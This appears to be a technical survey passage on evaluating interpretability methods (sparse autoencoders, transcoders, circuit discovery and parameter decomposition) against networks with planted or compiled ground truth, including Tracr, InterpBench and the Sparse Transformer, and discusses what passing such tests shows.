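| BatchTopK | keeps the largest activations in a batch of inputs, K per input on average |
| JumpReLU | keeps activations above a threshold learned for each entry |
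| Matryoshka | also requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input alone, at several lengths |
| Matching Pursuit | picks one entry at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next |

An SAE recovers a feature if some column of W_dec points in the feature's direction. Ideally, the latent for that column is also active exactly when the feature is. The rows of W_enc don't have to point in the features' directions, because a row that detects one feature well must not respond to the others. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The dot product with (1, −0.75) gives the strength of the first feature and is unaffected by the second, but the cosine similarity between (1, −0.75) and (1, 0) is only 0.8.

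A transcoder has more to recover. If the reference is a layer of neurons, a row of W_in should match a neuron's incoming vector, and the corresponding column of W_out should match that neuron's outgoing vector.

### The first planted features

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge ran an early test on planted features in 2022 at the AI company Conjecture. Each feature was a random direction, and there were twice as many features as dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. An SAE with an L1 penalty recovered almost all the directions. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought it might reconstruct the activations well without finding the features behind them.

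The SAE recovered the true features well only when the penalty was within a range spanning almost a factor of ten. The dictionary could be up to about eight times larger than the number of true features. If the penalty was too weak, the SAE could reconstruct its input accurately but still recover the features poorly. The method was also applied to a small language model, but the results differed so much from those of the artificial tests that the researchers called for further experiments.

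### Too few or too many active entries

Nobody knows how many features are active at once in a language model, so researchers have to choose L0. They usually treat the choice as a trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found that a wrong L0 also changes which directions the SAE learns.

Their smallest test had five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Two features were active on average, and one of the five tended to occur with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. An SAE with an L0 of 1.8 started at the correct dictionary but moved away from it during training. Its entries for the other four features each came to include part of the feature they tended to occur with. When the correlations were negative, those entries included a negative amount of that feature.

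A smaller example shows what the SAE gains by this. Let A and B be perpendicular features with a strength of 1 when active, and suppose that A accompanies B half the time but is otherwise rare. An SAE that can use only one entry per input, and has no constant term, can't represent both at once. With the correct dictionary, the squared error is 0 when B is active alone and 1 when both are active, so it averages 0.5 over these inputs. If the entry for B tilts about 32 degrees towards A, the errors become 0.28 and 0.11, which average 0.19. The tilt lowers the reconstruction error even though the entry no longer matches B. If the SAE could use two entries per input, the correct dictionary would have no error, so tilting would not help.

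Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then planted 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 active. The SAE learned them exactly at an L0 of 11. At 18, many entries were still correct, but at 5 every entry was affected. The faulty dictionary at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would have favored the faulty one.

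Part of that gap may come from the constant terms, which were zero in the correct dictionary but trainable in the SAE. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the size of the gap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the expected error when L0 is below the true value, so gradient descent leads away from it.

An SAE whose L0 is too low early in training can keep wrong features even after its L0 rises. An SAE whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training kept many wrong features, whereas one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 ended up with the correct ones.

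In real language models, the true L0 is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder vectors, since entries that absorb the same feature become more alike. In the 50-feature test, this average was lowest at the true L0. In one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on classification tasks that use only a few dictionary entries. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs are too sparse. The evidence is indirect, and because the curve for the Gemma layer was nearly flat over a wide range above 200, the measure is better at ruling out very low values than at finding the right one.

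### Crowded features

The right L0 may not be enough if the features are crowded together. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active, and gave each SAE the correct number of entries and L0.

When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE found only 3 of the 3,200 at a cosine threshold of 0.8, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. Yet these three designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which many researchers would consider reasonably good. In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the other designs recovered between 7% and 9%. The SAEs found almost exclusively the most common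 features.

This is a hard test. In compressed sensing, one can work out which k of N known directions are active if the number of dimensions exceeds roughly k ln(N/k), up to a constant factor. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) also uses this rule. For 20 out of 3,200 the threshold is about 102, so 100 dimensions are borderline. For the 50-feature test it is only about 17. But the TopK result shows that an SAE could learn the directions when all features were equally common, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the other designs' worse results.

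An SAE's encoder may be at fault because it has only one layer. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that such an encoder can't recover every possible sparse combination if there are more features than dimensions. The theorem concerns the worst case, so an encoder could still be right about most inputs.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* suggests that an SAE's dictionary is a bigger problem than its encoder. It compares SAEs with sparse coding, which solves a separate optimisation problem for each input instead of using a trained encoder. Sparse coding recovered the known features better, even when there were enough dimensions for theory to guarantee exact recovery. When the experimenters replaced the SAE's encoder with this optimisation but kept its dictionary, most of the disadvantage remained. Sparse coding did much better with a dictionary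 it had learned itself. Attaching a better encoder to a trained SAE is therefore not enough to recover the correct features.

### A benchmark with correlations and a hierarchy

Features in a real network are neither equally common nor independent. A network that represents "dog" and "animal", for instance, will rarely represent the first without the second. *SynthSAEBench*, also by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, builds such relationships into a standard test with 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions. It generates each activation in four steps:

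1. Draw a Gaussian number for each feature, with weak correlations between features. A feature becomes active if its number exceeds a threshold, which is lower for common features.
2. Give every active feature a random strength.
3. Apply the hierarchy. A child feature such as "dog" stays active only if its parent "animal" is active. Among siblings such as "dog" and "bird", only one can remain active, and its strength rises and falls with the parent's.
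4. Multiply each strength by the feature's direction, add up the results and add a constant vector.

About two thirds of the features belong to one of 128 family trees, and the rest are outside the hierarchy. Base probabilities range from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest, and about 34 features are active at a time. The compressed-sensing rule gives about 210 for these numbers, well below 768, so the features are much less crowded than in the test with 3,200 directions. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 entries, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that SAEs for language models also have fewer entries than the model has features.

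They trained five dictionary designs with L0 values from 15 to 45 and scored both the directions and the firing of the dictionary entries. To score firing, they treated each entry as a detector for its best-matching feature and calculated its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high.

| Design | Reconstruction | Recovery of directions and firing |
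|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | poor | best, with a peak F1 of about 0.88 |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | in between, about equal | in between, about equal |
| Matching Pursuit | best | poor |

Raising L0 increased recall but lowered precision in every SAE design, and no design had a near-perfect F1 at any L0. For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression on the correct labels for each of the 4,096 most common features. These classifiers had an average F1 of 0.974, so a linear readout can detect the features much more reliably than the SAEs did. The gap is partly due to the scoring, because each classifier had a threshold chosen to maximise its F1, while an SAE entry counted as firing whenever its activation was above zero.

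Matching Pursuit shows most clearly that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well without recovering the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536. As the number of dimensions decreased, the features overlapped more and the other designs reconstructed the activations less well, whereas Matching Pursuit reconstructed them better but recovered the features less well. Its step-by-step selection can apparently use accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error without finding the features.

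When the strengths of the features varied more, the SAEs' directions became more accurate, but their F1 for detecting when features fired fell. Strong activations make a direction easier to learn, while weak ones are hard to tell from the overlap of other features.

*SynthSAEBench* concludes that the bottleneck is the design and training of SAEs, because its features are linear directions by construction. Nonlinear features therefore can't explain failures on the benchmark, though they could still contribute to failures on language models, as could SAE design and training. The benchmark also gives the SAE only a quarter as many entries as there are features, which makes perfect recovery harder by rewarding entries that mix several features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider this part of the problem to solve because they expect the same mismatch in language models. They acknowledge that nobody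 knows how many features a language model has or how strongly those features are correlated, so the benchmark's settings for both are guesses.

### A language model with a reference inside

The Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues moves the test from planted activations to natural language. It has five layers and 256 dimensions, and it learned from TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons and computes

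y = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

with K = 8. Its output is therefore a sum of at most eight columns of V_out, each multiplied by a positive activation. This is the structure that SAEs and transcoders assume, so the neurons' weight vectors can serve as the reference.

The strict limit is also supposed to make the neurons specialise and so become readable. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and limits, then chose the sparsest one with few dead neurons (neurons that almost never fire). In that model, 3.5% of the neurons were dead.

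To measure readability, they sampled 100 neurons and had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, describe each one from the passages on which it was most active. GPT-4o-mini then used only that description to sort 20 new passages, ten with the neuron active and ten with it silent. The score is the average accuracy:

| Model | Neurons per layer | Active at once | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | | | 0.500 |
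| Dense model with about the same loss | 1,024 | no limit | 0.605 |
| Dense model with the same width | 8,192 | no limit | 0.667 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

The Sparse Transformer is thus about three and a half times as far above chance as the dense model with the same loss. Most of this improvement comes from limiting the number of active neurons, since width alone helps only slightly. The researchers inspected 20 random neurons themselves and found a recognisable concept for each, such as loud noises, planning verbs or the moral at the end of a story.

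The labels fit strong activations better than weak ones. One neuron fires most strongly on the colon or dash before a surprising object, as in "something they had never seen before:". It also fires, at about a tenth of its maximum, on "that" and "it" in sentences that don't introduce such an object. The automated test is unlikely to reveal this, because it favours passages with strong activations.

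Small groups of neurons can account for many of the model's predictions. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat". Leaving only 11 neurons on preserves 96% of that word's probability, while switching off only those 11 reduces it to 20% of its original value. For 15 of the 16 prompts Korznikov and colleagues tested, at most 50 neurons were enough to preserve 95% of the probability, and the median was 12. Such a group isn't always necessary, though. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" in one prompt, but switching them off still left 90% of the probability, so other neurons can produce the same prediction.

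### SAE against transcoder

Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and a transcoder on the third layer. Both had 8,192 entries with eight active, the same as the layer. The transcoder's normalised squared error was 0.010, compared with 0.038 for the SAE. The transcoder's output vectors were also closer to the neurons' outgoing vectors, with a mean maximum cosine similarity of 0.709, compared with 0.465 for the SAE's decoder vectors.

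The researchers describe this as an improvement of 52.6%. But random vectors would already score about 0.24 here, and the transcoder's score exceeds that baseline by about twice as much as the SAE's does. The rows of W_enc had an MMCS of 0.410 with the outgoing vectors, but this number is less informative because encoder vectors don't have to match the features they detect.

The SAE scored low even though this layer's activations are sparse sums of fixed directions and the SAE had the correct number of entries and the correct K. Failures on language models are often explained by saying that their activations may not be such sums, but that explanation doesn't apply here. The SAE could have used V_out as its dictionary, but training produced a different one. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an SAE can reach a low error with directions that are geometrically convenient but have little to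 do with the layer's mechanism. A transcoder has less freedom because it has to predict y from x for all kinds of inputs.

Unlike the transcoder, the SAE has to infer from y alone which neurons are active. Suppose the outgoing vectors were random and the encoder measured y along each of them. If seven active neurons contributed with strength 1 and an eighth with strength 0.3, the reading for the eighth would be around 0.3. Accidental overlaps between the vectors would give the highest-scoring inactive neuron a reading of about 0.63, so TopK would usually choose an inactive neuron instead. A trained encoder can reduce such errors somewhat, but the transcoder can avoid them completely by copying the incoming vectors, which determine exactly which neurons are active.

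This obstacle probably isn't the whole explanation. With 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, accidental overlaps were much larger, but the TopK SAE still learned nearly all the directions when the features were equally common. It failed on most of them when their frequencies differed. The Sparse Transformer's neurons also fire at very different rates (from 0.01% to 0.45% of tokens in four examples from Korznikov and colleagues), and many tend to fire together. Both properties make planted features harder to recover.

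### Does the transcoder win by resemblance?

A transcoder with K = 8 has the same width and almost the same form as the layer it imitates, so it could reach zero error by copying every neuron. The SAE is not guaranteed to have such a solution. The comparison might therefore favor the transcoder because it resembles this particular layer.

Korznikov and colleagues answer this objection by changing the sparsity rule, so that neither method matches the layer exactly. The scores are averages over three training runs:

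| Rule | Error, transcoder | Error, SAE | Outgoing vectors, transcoder | Outgoing vectors, SAE | Incoming vectors, transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, K = 8 | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 | 0.564 |
| TopK, K = 4 | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 | 0.493 |
| TopK, K = 16 | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 | 0.593 |
| BatchTopK, K = 8 | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 | 0.564 |
| Matryoshka, K = 8 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 | 0.422 |

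The transcoder had the higher MMCS and the lower error every time, and results varied little between runs. So its advantage doesn't depend on having exactly the right K or the same selection rule. But every version still has 8,192 entries, multiplies x by one matrix, keeps a few large activations and multiplies them by a second matrix, so most of the resemblance remains. Gated neurons like Gemma's would be a harder test, as would a dictionary of the wrong size.

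The transcoder closely resembles the layer and could have copied it exactly, but its incoming vectors have an MMCS of only 0.564. Training may have got stuck before it copied every neuron, as often happens when a student is as wide as its teacher. This happened in Tian's experiments and in the full-width copy of Gemma's layer.

A toy experiment by Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows another way for a transcoder to go wrong. The layer to imitate computes the absolute value of each input entry, using two ReLU neurons per entry:

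yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

With varied sparse inputs, the transcoder learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the inputs identical, with ones in the first three entries and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder developed a new unit that fired on this input and produced the whole output for it. The layer has no such unit, but adding it lowers the sparsity penalty because the transcoder needs only one active unit for the repeated input instead of three.

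The false unit became more prominent with more repetition or a stronger penalty. It disappeared when Olah also trained the transcoder to match the layer's response to small changes in the input, though some of the other units remained slightly distorted. Olah calls these results very preliminary. They are still relevant to the Sparse Transformer because children's stories often repeat phrases such as "once upon a time", and MMCS wouldn't directly reveal false units for such phrases.

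A cross-layer transcoder reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the outputs of several later ones, which gives it more ways to depart from the original mechanism than a single-layer transcoder has. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested one on a small network with a known logical circuit. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single-step circuits that produced the same behaviour. The Sparse Transformer comparison covers only one layer, so it can't detect this kind of error.

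### Neurons as a stand-in for features

The Sparse Transformer's neurons are units of its computation whether or not they are readable, so the comparison shows that the transcoder was better at recovering neurons. It shows that the transcoder was better at recovering features only if the neurons are features, and the main evidence for that is the readability score of 0.866.

That score is weaker evidence than it may seem, because SAEs with partly random, frozen weights scored 0.87 on a similar automated test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, though in a different model. A high score shows that a description predicts when a neuron is active, but not that the neuron is the right unit. Two neurons that usually fire together could jointly represent one feature. An SAE might reasonably merge them into one entry, and the match score would count this as an error. Korznikov and colleagues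 didn't report how readable the SAE's own entries were, so it is unclear whether the SAE learned meaningless directions or a different but sensible description.

The model is also small. Korznikov and colleagues say its neurons handle surface patterns, characters' states and simple storytelling conventions, and that a model this size can't represent features for abstract reasoning or extensive knowledge of the world. They tested only one layer of one model, so the close agreement between training runs doesn't show how much the result would vary with another reference.

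Larger versions may be feasible. According to a formula fitted to the 35 models, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss the same. Nobody has checked whether this holds for models with more than five layers or for more varied text.

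## Networks built or trained to follow a specified mechanism

Training produced the Sparse Transformer's neurons, so they may not be the right units. An experimenter can avoid this uncertainty by choosing a mechanism and then writing or training a network's weights to follow it.

A common alternative is to use a circuit that researchers found by hand in an ordinary model. A popular example is a circuit in the language model GPT-2 small for indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to" with the right name. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tested this circuit in *InterpBench* by replacing the activation of one component at a time with its activation for another sentence. Replacing a component in the circuit changed the output in 2.8% of cases on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside it. But some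 components outside the circuit had a larger effect than some inside. Replacing the activation of the first layer's MLP changed the output almost every time, yet the circuit omits this MLP because the researchers who found the circuit had not studied it. A method scored against this circuit would therefore be penalized for correctly including the MLP.

### Compiling a program into weights

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token of its input. Attention heads carry information from one token's list to another's, while MLPs process each list separately. Both add their results to the lists, where later layers can read them.

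Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights without any training. The programs are in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An operation on single tokens becomes an MLP, and an operation that selects tokens and averages a value over them becomes an attention head. This program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

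```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input "x a c x", it gives these values:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tokens averaged | 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. Draw a graph of the program's operations and their inputs.
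2. Work out which values each variable can take.
3. Translate each operation into an MLP or an attention head. An MLP for categories, such as letters, works as a lookup table.
4. Assign these parts to layers so that every variable exists before another part needs it.
5. Reserve separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The compiled network represents each token with 14 numbers. Twelve encode the input, including the token's letter and position, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. The first MLP writes is_x. The second attention layer writes frac_prevs, which is an average that the attention head calculates by giving almost equal weight to the selected tokens and practically none to the others. The first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing and are there only because the architecture alternates between the two types of layer.

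An experimenter therefore knows every weight, what every dimension means, where each variable first appears and which parts are idle. This knowledge can expose subtle errors. For example, a probe (a simple classifier that reads a property from the activations) trained to detect whether a token is an x would succeed before the first MLP, because the input encoding already has a dimension for that letter. It would be wrong to conclude that the network had already computed is_x.

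The weights are very different from those of an ordinary transformer. Most are zero, and every variable has its own dimensions, so there is no superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream, while keeping the other weights fixed. They reduced the x-counting network's residual stream from 14 dimensions to 6 without hurting its performance. With 8 dimensions, is_x and frac_prevs still had mostly separate dimensions, the position variables overlapped, and the letters that the program doesn't need were no longer represented.

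Compression can also change the algorithm a network uses. A compressed network for sorting numbers was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original, even though the training loss rewarded matching the original's output at every layer. The original had a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, whereas the compressed network seemed to store the position as a single number. The compiler's labels therefore no longer described the compressed network exactly.

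### Training a transformer to follow a circuit

*InterpBench* instead uses the program to guide the training of a new transformer. The experimenter assigns each part of the program's circuit to an attention head or MLP in the new network. Training uses interchange interventions, in which the network processes one input while one of its components takes the activation it had for another input.

Suppose the x-counting network processes "x a c x", but the MLP assigned to is_x takes its activations from "a a x x". If the network follows the program, its output should change from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to the fractions for the other input, which are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/2. The same swap in a component that is not part of the circuit should change nothing. The training loss has three terms:

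- The **interchange loss** compares the outputs of the network and the program after the same swap in both.
- The **strictness loss** compares the network's output after a swap outside the circuit with the correct output for the original input.
- The **behaviour loss** compares the network's output without any swap with the correct output.

The interchange and behaviour losses each have a weight of 1, and the strictness loss has a weight between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. Gupta and colleagues added the strictness loss to an earlier method. Without this loss, components outside the circuit often affected the output, because nothing in training prevented this.

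The collection contains 86 models, 85 of which follow Tracr programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from a collection called TracrBench. The 86th model follows a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. The main evaluation covers 16 of the Tracr models, all trained until they passed every interchange and strictness check on held-out inputs.

The weights of *InterpBench* models are distributed much more like those of an ordinary transformer than the weights of compiled networks are. For the x-counting program, the KL divergence (a measure of how far two distributions differ) from the ordinary model's weight distribution was 0.16 for the *InterpBench* model and 6.87 for the compiled network. The divergence only reflects how often weights of each size occur, so shuffling the weights would not change it. A second comparison used a circuit-discovery method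 to decide which components to remove. Across several removal thresholds, the accuracy of the *InterpBench* models had a 0.80 correlation with that of ordinary models, compared with 0.57 for compiled networks.

In exchange, the circuit is less certain. Swapping a single component outside it changed at most 9% of outputs in any of the 16 models, and usually none. But training had tested these components only one at a time, so two of them could have learned to compensate for each other. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the activations of all components outside the circuit with their averages, accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. The x-counting model gave no output within 0.05 of the correct fraction, and about 84% were within 0.25, a wide margin for a number between 0 and 1.

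Gupta and colleagues respond that replacing so many activations at once can push a network into states it never normally reaches, and they expect ordinary models to have the same problem. This could explain the result, but so could computation outside the circuit. For the 69 models they added later, they changed the strictness loss to swap about half of the components outside the circuit at once, which discourages backup computation there.

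### Five circuit-discovery methods

These models can be used to grade methods that search for circuits automatically. Gupta and colleagues scored each method by its AUC for distinguishing connections in the true circuit from all others. Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) works backwards from the output and removes connections when doing so makes little difference. The table compares it with the other four methods. The third column gives the probability that ACDC's score on a randomly chosen model is higher than the other method's score on a randomly chosen model, so 0.5 means neither method has an advantage.

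| Method | How it chooses connections | Probability that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork Probing | learns which components to keep | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Edgewise Subnetwork Probing | learns which connections to keep | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Edge Attribution Patching (EAP) | estimates the effect of every connection from gradients | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | does the same with gradients averaged along a path | 0.56 | 0.10 |

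ACDC clearly beat ordinary Subnetwork Probing, although the two were about equal in an earlier comparison based partly on circuits found by hand. Its advantage over the edgewise version of Subnetwork Probing is statistically significant (p = 0.03) but tiny. The test named in the paper ignores which model each score came from and would give a p-value of about 0.7 for an effect this small on 16 models. The reported value therefore probably comes from a paired test, which can detect a small advantage if it appears on most models.

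The training procedure may also have affected the ranking. The gradients in these models were very small, possibly because training continued until the models passed every check. That puts EAP at a disadvantage it might not have in an ordinary model. But EAP with integrated gradients also relies on gradients, and its scores were statistically indistinguishable from ACDC's.

### Splitting weights instead of activations

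The circuits in *InterpBench* consist of whole attention heads and MLPs, but a mechanism may use parts of many components. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* therefore proposes splitting the network's weights into mechanisms. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), looks for a set of components P₁, P₂ and so on, each with as many entries as the network has weights. Three losses shape them:

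- The components must add up to the network's weights.
- For each input, the few components that matter most, as estimated from gradients, must reproduce the network's output without the others.
- Each component should be simple, ideally reading from one direction and writing to one direction.

The first test used a network that compresses its inputs into fewer numbers and then reconstructs them:

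x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column c of W matters only when input c is active, so the natural choice is to count each column as one mechanism. With five inputs and two hidden dimensions, standard matrix factorisations such as singular value decomposition could find at most two components. APD found all five, with a mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) of 0.998. Five random directions in two dimensions would score about 0.79, but APD also reached 0.996 on a version with 40 inputs and ten hidden dimensions. The recovered columns were too short, averaging 89% of the correct length in the smaller test and 94% in the larger. APD was also fragile on the smaller test, where it worked only after a change to how it estimated importance.

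The second test used the "compressed computation" network, the earlier example with 50 neurons for 100 ReLU functions. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions. Removing half of the components barely affected the output when the components for the active inputs were kept, but greatly increased the error when those were removed. Some components also handled part of a second function, more often in a version that spread the 50 neurons over two layers.

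*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaces the choice of the few most important components with a trained estimate of each component's importance, gᵢ, between 0 and 1. During training, it multiplies each component by a random number between gᵢ and 1. If gᵢ is 0, the component can be anywhere from fully absent to fully present, and the output must stay the same. A penalty keeps the estimates low, so a component gets a high estimate only if the network needs it. The method ran on all of APD's toy networks and, according to the paper's summary, identified their mechanisms better and without the shortening. Each component it finds lies within a single layer and reads and writes one direction, so finding larger mechanisms requires a further step that groups components.

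In these tests, researchers inferred the reference from a trained network instead of specifying it beforehand. Goodfire, which develops interpretability methods, notes that one would first have to accept that larger networks have "ground truth" mechanisms at all.

### A mistaken reference

The compressed-computation network shows how inferring superposition from low error can go wrong. It was trained to output x + ReLU(x) for each input x, with active inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. A residual connection carries the inputs past the neurons to the output, so the neurons seemingly only had to add the ReLU part. Leaving out that part gives a mean squared error of 1/6 per active input, so the simple solution, which omits it for half of the functions, has an average error of 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network reached an error of about 0.06 and treated all 100 functions alike.

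In the analysis mentioned earlier, first posted in June 2025, Bhagat and colleagues traced this advantage to a slight mixing of the inputs. The network represents its 100 inputs as fixed random vectors in 1,000 dimensions and uses the same vectors to read the outputs. The vectors are not quite perpendicular, with typical overlaps of about 0.03, so the residual connection leaks a little of each input into the other 99 outputs. If E is the matrix with these vectors as its rows and I is the identity matrix, the residual connection supplies EEᵀx instead of x. What remains for the neurons is

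ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − EEᵀ

When one input is active, the squared entries of Mx sum to about 0.033 on average, a fifth of the 0.167 for the ReLU part, so the mixing is large enough to matter.

Bhagat and colleagues then varied the strength of the mixing. The error fell almost linearly as the mixing grew from zero, but rose again once the mixing became too strong. The neurons' weight vectors lay mostly in the 50 dimensions along which M was most positive. Mixing makes some directions in the input more important than others, which probably lets 50 neurons represent mainly the more important half.

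To test whether mixing only helped training find a good solution that would then work without it, they trained a network with mixing and then continued its training with clean targets. Its error immediately rose to the level of the simple solution or above. They also built weights directly from M, without any training, and these had lower error than the simple solution. They have not fully explained the trained network, whose error was lower still, but there is strong evidence that its advantage depended on mixing.

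*Interpretability in Parameter Space*, the APD paper, suggested that the network might depend less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition does, and used the name "compressed computation" for this reason. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* gives a hand-built example of computation in superposition, a layer that approximately computes the logical AND of every pair of its input features. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies the AND task in trained networks, says that the two phenomena are hard to tell apart in earlier toy models because those models have hidden layers narrower than their inputs.

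The APD test used one ReLU function per component as its reference, which left out the correction for mixing. Comparing APD's components with the network's neurons couldn't have revealed the omission, because the comparison measured only how each neuron carried an input to the output with the same number, and mixing affects only the other outputs. The agreement shows that APD grouped the weights by input, but not that it found the network's whole mechanism. Any later test that uses this network with the original reference has the same problem.

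Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accepted the criticism and built the fourth-power-loss network described earlier as a replacement, which they plan to use as a new test for parameter decomposition. They also worked out most of its mechanism. Given the list of neurons that serve each function, three numbers define a network whose loss is 13% higher than the trained one's. The extra loss comes from differences between individual weights that they can't yet fully explain, so this reference is also incomplete.

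### Comparison with trained teachers

| Network | How certain is the structure? | How natural are the weights? | What is the reference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student of a fixed teacher | exact for the teacher, but needs checking in the student | the student's come from ordinary training, often on an artificial task | neurons or feature directions |
| Tracr | exact | hand-designed and mostly zero | a circuit and its variables |
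| *InterpBench* | supported by swaps, but not exact | close to those of ordinary small transformers | a circuit of attention heads and MLPs |
| Toy networks for parameter decomposition | inferred after training | from ordinary training, but in tiny networks | parts of the weights, one per function |

Training makes the weights more natural but lets the network depart more from the specification, as the compressed sorting network and some student networks did. Interchange training limits such departures by also testing intermediate steps, but only for the swaps it includes.

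The type of reference determines which methods an experimenter can evaluate. A teacher with one hidden layer has directions to compare with an SAE's dictionary, but no chain of steps for a circuit-discovery method to find. An *InterpBench* model has such a chain, but its reference doesn't specify which direction inside an MLP represents is_x. Gupta and colleagues didn't test SAEs on their models, partly because each performs only one task and so has very few features.

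Tracr provides both the steps of the computation and the directions that represent its features, but each feature has its own dimensions, so reading the activations is enough to find it. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the residual stream, which would spread every feature over many dimensions while the steps and directions would still be known exactly. But the rotated directions would still be perpendicular, so the network would still have no superposition.

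## Whether passing a ground-truth test validates a method

Researchers want to use interpretability methods on networks whose structure nobody knows, so a good result on a network with known structure matters mainly if it carries over. Suppose an SAE recovers 95% of the features that an experimenter planted in artificial activations. To conclude that the same kind of SAE finds most of a language model's features, we need four premises:

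1. The reference is correct, meaning that the features or circuit used for scoring really are in the test network.
2. The score measures recovery, so a method can't get a high score without finding the reference.
3. The method succeeds, with a score well above chance that holds up when someone repeats the experiment.
4. The test network resembles the language model in the respects that affect whether the method works.

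### The premises at their strongest

The ground truth is most reliable when the experimenter fixed it in advance, as with planted features, a teacher network's weights or a compiled program. Ground truth that researchers infer from a trained network is less reliable, as the dispute over compressed computation showed.

Small test cases, such as exact copies and blends, can show that a score is bad, but only for errors the experimenter thinks of. Success is easier to establish, because anyone can repeat the test and compare the result with chance and with simpler methods.

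Resemblance is the hardest premise to defend because it concerns a network whose internal structure nobody knows. The best defence is an analogy with biology. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) compares test networks to model organisms such as fruit flies and mice, which biologists study in depth before applying the resulting tools to other species. The ideal test network would be open, cheap to use and representative of many others. Its training would be repeatable, and there would be several copies trained with different random seeds. So far, researchers have mostly used networks that meet only some of these criteria.

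Mice and humans share ancestors and many genes, so biologists have independent reasons to expect similar mechanisms. The analogy is weak here because planted features share with a language model only what the experimenter chose to include. A small language model trained on real text fits the analogy better, because it has the same kind of architecture and training as a large one.

Sharkey and colleagues regard hand-built networks as one of several ways to test an interpretation. Their highest standard is that a method should beat relevant alternatives on real tasks that nobody selected to make it look good. They also warn that focusing on toy models could reward methods that don't generalise to settings that matter for safety.

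### What a pass and a failure each show

Many ground-truth tests are easier than the real problem, because the experimenter knows how many features there are and leaves out complications that a language model would have. This makes a failure more informative than a pass, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of working on language models before anyone tests it:

| Test | Pass rate of methods that work on language models | Pass rate of methods that don't | Chance that the method works after a pass | Chance that it works after a failure |
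|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Hard | 60% | 5% | 92% | 30% |

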